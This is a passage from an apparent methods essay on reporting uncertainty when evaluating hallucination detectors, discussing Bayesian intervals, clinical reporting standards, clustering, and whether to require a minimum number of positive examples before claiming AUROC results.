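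Bowyer and colleagues' case for Bayesian intervals is a little weaker than it looks. In the main simulations, they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which gives it an advantage. When they tried other distributions, its coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard intervals. But for F1, their prior has the effect of adding one item to each of the four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives). Two of those items are artificial positives, which is a lot when there are only eight real ones. They didn't test AUROC or AP.

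Clinical reporting standards come closer to what a detector paper needs. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, requires authors to report the test results against the reference diagnosis and the precision of accuracy estimates, and to distinguish cut-offs fixed in advance from exploratory ones. TRIPOD, for prediction models, requires the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis. In a detector test, the outcome events are the hallucinations. The US Food and Drug Administration also requires companies to report confidence intervals when seeking approval for AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*.

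Researchers outside medicine often report less. Anglin informally searched for psychology papers that used language models and reported precision, recall or F1, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

### Should there be a minimum number of positives?

A journal or benchmark could refuse to publish an AUROC based on fewer than, say, 30 positives. This rule would be easy to check and would make researchers estimate how many positives to expect before they start labelling. It would also have kept several fragile results in this field out of the main results tables. Round-number minimums have some precedent. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time takes about 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

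Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming a cut-off because the sample size at which standard intervals become reliable depends on the context. The medical imaging study supports this, since the number of cases needed for reliable and precise intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. A typical interval for the average overlap between predicted and true outlines narrowed to a width of 0.05 with about 250 images, while a typical AUROC interval was still wider than that with 1,000.

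A simple count of positive examples also ignores clustering. Anglin gives the example of 400 positive texts with a recall of 0.90 and an intra-class correlation of 0.1. The 95% interval for recall is ±0.043 if each person wrote ten of the texts and ±0.093 if each wrote 50. Thirty hallucinated claims from two answers would meet a minimum of 30 but provide very little evidence about the detector's performance.

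The strongest objection to the minimum is that it might encourage researchers who fall short to add synthetic hallucinations or leave out models that rarely hallucinate. The published evidence would then over-represent weak models and hard questions, although detectors for capable models most need testing.

A minimum number of positives therefore makes more sense for claims than for publication. Authors can publish the ranks of any number of positives, but shouldn't claim that one detector beats another if they have fewer than six. To present an AUROC as accurate to within 0.10, they need about 27 independent positives if the true AUROC is near 0.8, and should plan for about 35 if they can't predict the true AUROC.

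A limit on interval width would adapt better to each test, but it can't replace a count of positives, because five positives that happen to have similar ranks can give a DeLong interval narrow enough to pass almost any limit.
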